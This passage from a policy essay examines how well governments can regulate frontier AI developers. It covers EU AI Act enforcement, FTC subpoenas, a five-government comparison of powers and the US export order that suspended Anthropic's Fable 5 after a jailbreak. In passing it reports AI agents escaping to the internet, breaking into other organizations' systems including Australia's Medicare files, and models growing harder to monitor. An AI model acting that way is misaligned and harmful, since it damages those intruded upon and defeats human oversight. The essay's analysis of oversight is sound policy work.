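Part of the problem was that the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office usually leads the case, so Ireland had to lead the cases against many of the largest technology companies. The AI Act avoids this bottleneck by letting the Commission fine model providers directly.

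But the Commission is more exposed to trade disputes. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the EU's Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Bloomberg reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase these tensions.

This pressure has not stopped EU enforcement. The Commission announced its findings against Meta in December. But the pressure could still delay a case or reduce a fine, and outsiders would struggle to tell political caution from careful legal work. Officials also have ordinary reasons to hesitate. A case takes staff away from other companies, a defeat in court would weaken later threats, and a developer under investigation may share less information voluntarily.

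### The enforcement record

By early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor any of the three states had announced a penalty against a frontier developer under these AI laws. The Commission had gone furthest. Bloomberg reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about incidents in which their models reached the internet and broke into other organizations' systems.

Officials had asked for further details by late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They wanted to know how many incidents had happened, how these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

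Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

Campaigners want faster action. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Uuk reports that in November three civil society groups asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies say about their computing power and test results, which would make any later penalty easier to defend.

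Until August 2027, the Commission cannot fully enforce the EU's rules for models that were already on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

Of the three US states' AI laws, only California's SB 53 is already in force. California's case against OpenAI relies on older laws, so winning it would not lead to a penalty under SB 53.

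Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to fine AI developers. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scams. At that pace, a case opened now over the escaped agents would reach the same stage in mid-2029.

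## Why a strong state can have a weak regulator

Until Congress changed the law in 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration had weaker powers over cosmetics than over drugs. It could keep an untested drug off the market but could not order a company to recall a dangerous face cream. Many governments have a similar gap in their powers over frontier AI. They can tax wages at source but have no agency that can inspect a developer's logs.

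In *The European Regulatory State and Global Public Policy* (2007), the political scientists David Bach and Abraham Newman examined why some governments with large markets shape global rules and others do not. They attributed the difference partly to regulatory capacity, which has three components: expertise, coherence (clear authority over the subject, not split between rival bodies) and the power to impose sanctions. Bach and Newman were studying influence between countries, but a regulator facing a single company needs the same things.

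### How regulator capacity differs from state capacity

State capacity describes a whole government, so a strong state can still have an agency that lacks the capacity to regulate. For example, CAISI, the US federal body that tests AI models, can't use the tax service's auditors unless they are lent to it. Hanson and Sigman found that a country's different kinds of capacity rise and fall together, but they compared national averages, which cannot show whether a particular agency is capable.

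A mandate also limits how an agency can use its skills and powers. Britain's data protection regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for misusing personal data. If an unmonitored AI agent never touches personal data, responsibility for it falls to another regulator or to none.

Whether a regulator has enough capacity also depends on how much activity it has to check. Suppose an agency's staff can properly examine 10,000 agent tasks a month. If a developer's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month, the staff can check 10% of them. If that number grows to a million, the staff can check only 1%, even though neither the agency nor the state has become less capable.

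Tax offices rarely have to rely on workers to report their own income, because employers and banks report it separately. In an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties and substantial evasion on self-reported income. An AI regulator has few outside sources, though cloud providers and the victims of attacks can supply some information.

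Researchers usually measure state capacity within a country's territory, but an AI company's engineers and logs may be in another country, beyond the regulator's powers.

Australia is a highly capable state by the usual measures, but it had to learn from OpenAI that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had known for weeks before it told the government. Australian privacy law requires organizations to report serious breaches of the personal information they hold, so the duty falls on the victim of an intrusion, who may not have noticed it. A law could instead require the developer to report by a deadline, but Australia would still need a way to enforce it against a company in San Francisco and to find out when the company first knew.

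### What five governments can see, judge and order

The table compares five governments' powers over frontier developers using the same three questions. A government may have stronger powers over other industries.

| Government | What can it see? | What can it judge? | What can it order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Models that developers share, and records that the Federal Trade Commission demands | Model abilities, through several agencies; harm to consumers | Export restrictions; changes to business practices, usually through a legal case |
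| European Union | Documents, source code and model weights, but not engineers' testimony about models | Compliance with the AI Act, with a small technical staff | Fines, and restrictions on models in the EU market |
| United Kingdom | Whatever developers agree to show its testers | Model abilities and safeguards, with a large expert staff | Nothing through its testers; other regulators have powers over data and online services |
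| California | Company filings, and evidence from subpoenas | Mostly legal questions | Penalties and possibly injunctions, through the courts |
| China | Training data and algorithms behind public services | Mainly the content that models produce | Corrections and suspension of services |

The United States can reach most of the leading developers in its own courts, but Congress has given no federal agency the job of regulating frontier AI safety. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the order divided the testing between several national security bodies, including the National Security Agency, instead of giving CAISI the central role. These bodies may know things about weapons and hacking that CAISI does not, but dividing the work can leave a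 developer with several testers and no clear decision-maker.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has come closest to acting as a safety regulator. In October it sent compulsory demands for information to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of a probe it began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath, and wants to know, among other things, whether the companies took reasonable precautions against models that act without authorization during tests.

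The FTC has broad power to investigate companies, but it can sue over only a narrower set of problems. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. A developer that ran thousands of unmonitored agents internally, without harming or misleading any customer, might not have broken that law. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind. It has to obtain an order against the company and then show that the company disobeyed it.

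The White House Accord of September 2026 is a voluntary promise of outside scrutiny, so no agency can punish a company simply for ignoring it. But the FTC might give the accord some legal force. The agency has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it could make the same argument against a company that falsely told customers it followed the accord.

The FTC's probe shows that it is willing to ask hard questions, but it is unclear whether the agency would bring such a case against the White House's wishes. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as seemingly more interested in American industry leadership than in regulation. Trump also dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025.

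**The European Union** has the clearest legal mandate of the five, but most of the companies are abroad. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish "developer states", where companies build the leading models, from "deployer states", where businesses adapt and use them. They expect deployer states to be fairly good at policing local businesses, which are numerous and have less market power. Only a few governments can enforce their rules on developers abroad. The EU ranks relatively high among them, but Hacker and colleagues still expect serious problems with competition for staff, officials leaving for industry and poor information.

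Since the EU's enforcement powers began, the first requests for information have shown that many foreign providers will at least reply, probably because they want to keep selling in Europe. That incentive depends on the size of the market, and it helps a regulator obtain documents more than it helps the regulator discover errors in them.

Hacker and colleagues recommend that smaller countries form coalitions to influence international technical standards, partly because each national standards body usually has one vote. This could improve the rules for developers, but someone would still have to check whether developers follow them.

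The United Kingdom has some of the best government testers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) among the bodies that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. AISI's staff could warn the company and the government if they found a dangerous flaw the day before a release, but they could not delay the release themselves.

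Other British regulators have the legal powers that AISI lacks. The data protection regulator can demand information and enter premises with a warrant, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Neither has a general mandate for the safety of frontier models. The UK therefore has the expertise and the sanctions in different organizations. Giving AISI legal powers would fix this, though developers might then share less with it than they do now.

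Unlike the EU, **California** is home to most of the leading American developers, so its Attorney General can question an engineer without crossing a border. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, describes US states as regulators of first resort where Congress has been slow to act. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most advanced models to avoid causing catastrophic harm and to build a way to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it, though he defended the state's right to act alone. The following year he signed SB 53, which contains neither requirement.

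California could probably require more of AI companies than its legislators have so far chosen to allow. The state depends heavily on taxes from its technology industry, which gives its politicians a reason to be careful about regulating it. Even with excellent staff, the state would also have trouble judging some risks. For example, working out whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge that only the federal government has.

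China has a lot of power over companies on its territory. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to tell inspectors the sources and types of their training data and how their algorithms work. Authorities can order corrections and suspend a service. They can also station officials inside a company, as seven government agencies did in 2021 during a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi.

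But the measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They could therefore leave out a company's internal agents, as parts of Western laws do. A 2024 technical document for companies carrying out the required assessments lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Officials could become skilled at checking what a chatbot says about politics while still knowing little about whether an agent can escape from a test.

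These texts show what Chinese officials are allowed to do, but much less of what they do in practice. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China has been quite lenient with its AI companies because it wants the industry to grow. A government that can shut down any company may still have little interest in how companies monitor their AI agents.

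### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government showed that it was far more able to stop an AI model than to judge whether it should. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards meant to make it safe for general use. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around those safeguards, known as a "jailbreak".

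Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the government's response to a call on 11 June that was meant to be about another topic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

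The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring it to get government approval before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any user abroad or any foreign national anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

Lutnick relied on export law, using an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly.

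Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law extends that far. The letter covered foreign nationals from every country, but the regulation it cited is about military-intelligence users in certain countries. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face but notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which left the courts little time to settle the question.

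The US government had inspected the model that it stopped. Anthropic says US officials helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody objected. Both statements come from Anthropic's side, though government involvement in testing before release fits with CAISI's normal work.

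The government had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that neither developers nor governments have a common standard for this. Officials believed the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, described it as making a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic replied that the researchers had found minor software flaws, and that every other model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted.

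Most of the close analysis seems to have come after the order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied.

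A regulator with clear authority might have resolved this in a day or two. It would have had Amazon's report, people who already knew the model, and a written test for when to act. The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how much warning the company got. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning asking the company to withdraw the model. Anthropic's source said the company was given 90 minutes to comply in a call at 1 p.m., with no details of the threat.

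The government did gain some access from the episode. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote in his letter ending the controls that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Officials had in effect used a blunt power, stopping a product, to get some of the information that a regulator would collect routinely. But the agreement covered only one company, and another developer could refuse the same terms until officials threatened it too.

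The order could also have shut out foreign regulators. As worded, it would have required Anthropic to get a licence before giving the model to testers at AISI or the European Commission, because they were abroad or foreign nationals. If the Commission had demanded access under the AI Act that week, Anthropic might have had to break either European or American law. A regulator with good legal powers and skilled staff can still lose access because of another government's decision.

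### Capable regulators in weaker states

Some agencies work well even when the government around them does not. The sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell studied several of them in *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), including Nigeria's food and drug regulator, NAFDAC. Under Dora Akunyili, who took charge in 2001, the agency restricted drug imports to a few ports and banned foreign manufacturers that it caught sending fake medicines. It also arranged for analysts in countries such as India and China to check medicines before companies shipped them to Nigeria.

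Those foreign checks are the part most relevant to AI. NAFDAC could not send police into an Indian factory, but it could refuse to let the factory's products into Nigeria. Its surveys later found far fewer unregistered drugs on sale, though these figures deserve some caution because the agency was measuring its own success.

NAFDAC also shows why a regulator still needs the rest of the state. Gunmen shot at Akunyili's car in 2003, and arsonists attacked the agency's buildings the following year. An agency can train good inspectors by itself, but it needs police to protect them and courts to convict the people they catch.

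AI regulators depend on the rest of the state for courts, funding and political backing. A subpoena is of little use if the courts take two years to enforce it. Legislators set the budgets and pay scales that determine whether an agency can hire anyone who understands a model's logs. Political backing matters most when a company complains to a minister, or when a foreign government threatens tariffs over a fine.

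Market size is another limit, and good staff cannot make up for it. Suppose a small country provides 0.2% of a developer's $40 billion annual turnover. If the developer left, it would lose

0.002 × $40 billion = $80 million a year.

An AI company might give up a country's market to avoid showing its training methods to a foreign inspector. The country could hire five of the world's best evaluators and still have nothing for them to evaluate, so it might do better to share evaluators and bargaining power with its neighbours.

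### Would deeper access help governments control AI companies?

A government might use stop orders against its critics, and this danger grows if its regulator can also read a developer's internal messages. This is a serious objection to giving a regulator deep access.

Anthropic had quarrelled with the Trump administration before the Fable order. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to bar their use for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it.

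The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* relays reports that the government was unlikely to extend the restriction to other developers, and that the order may have had more to do with the government's relationship with Anthropic than with the security risk. A person familiar with the matter told Axios the effect would be that "companies will not screw with the White House."

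Some evidence also supports a more innocent explanation. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and an official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level. OpenAI later delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. The public evidence doesn't establish the motive. This uncertainty is harmful because a developer that suspects a political motive will put more effort into pleasing the White House and possibly less into fixing its safeguards.

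Most of the proposed protections are legal. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Days before the order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has since called for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. Just Security suggests a simpler step, that the Commerce Department publish what the threat is, what would resolve it and whether other models might face the same treatment.

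The US Constitution provides another limit. Courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the Fable letter was on "very shaky legal ground". But Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties and obeyed within hours, without waiting for a judge to rule. Constitutional rights may not protect a company from an order that harms it within a week, because enforcing them can take months.

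Refusing to create an AI regulator would not have prevented the Fable order either, since Lutnick used a general power over exports. A dedicated regulator with published standards might make such orders rarer, because officials would have to explain why they bypassed it. But it might also give a hostile government another weapon against the company and much better knowledge of its secrets.

The risk depends partly on what the law lets inspectors ask. An official checking whether a company monitors its AI agents does not need to know which politicians the staff support or how a model answers questions about the president. A statute could bar inspectors from asking about either subject and prevent other agencies from using the regulator's files for unrelated purposes. Companies would then have specific grounds to refuse an improper request, if they trusted the courts to back them.
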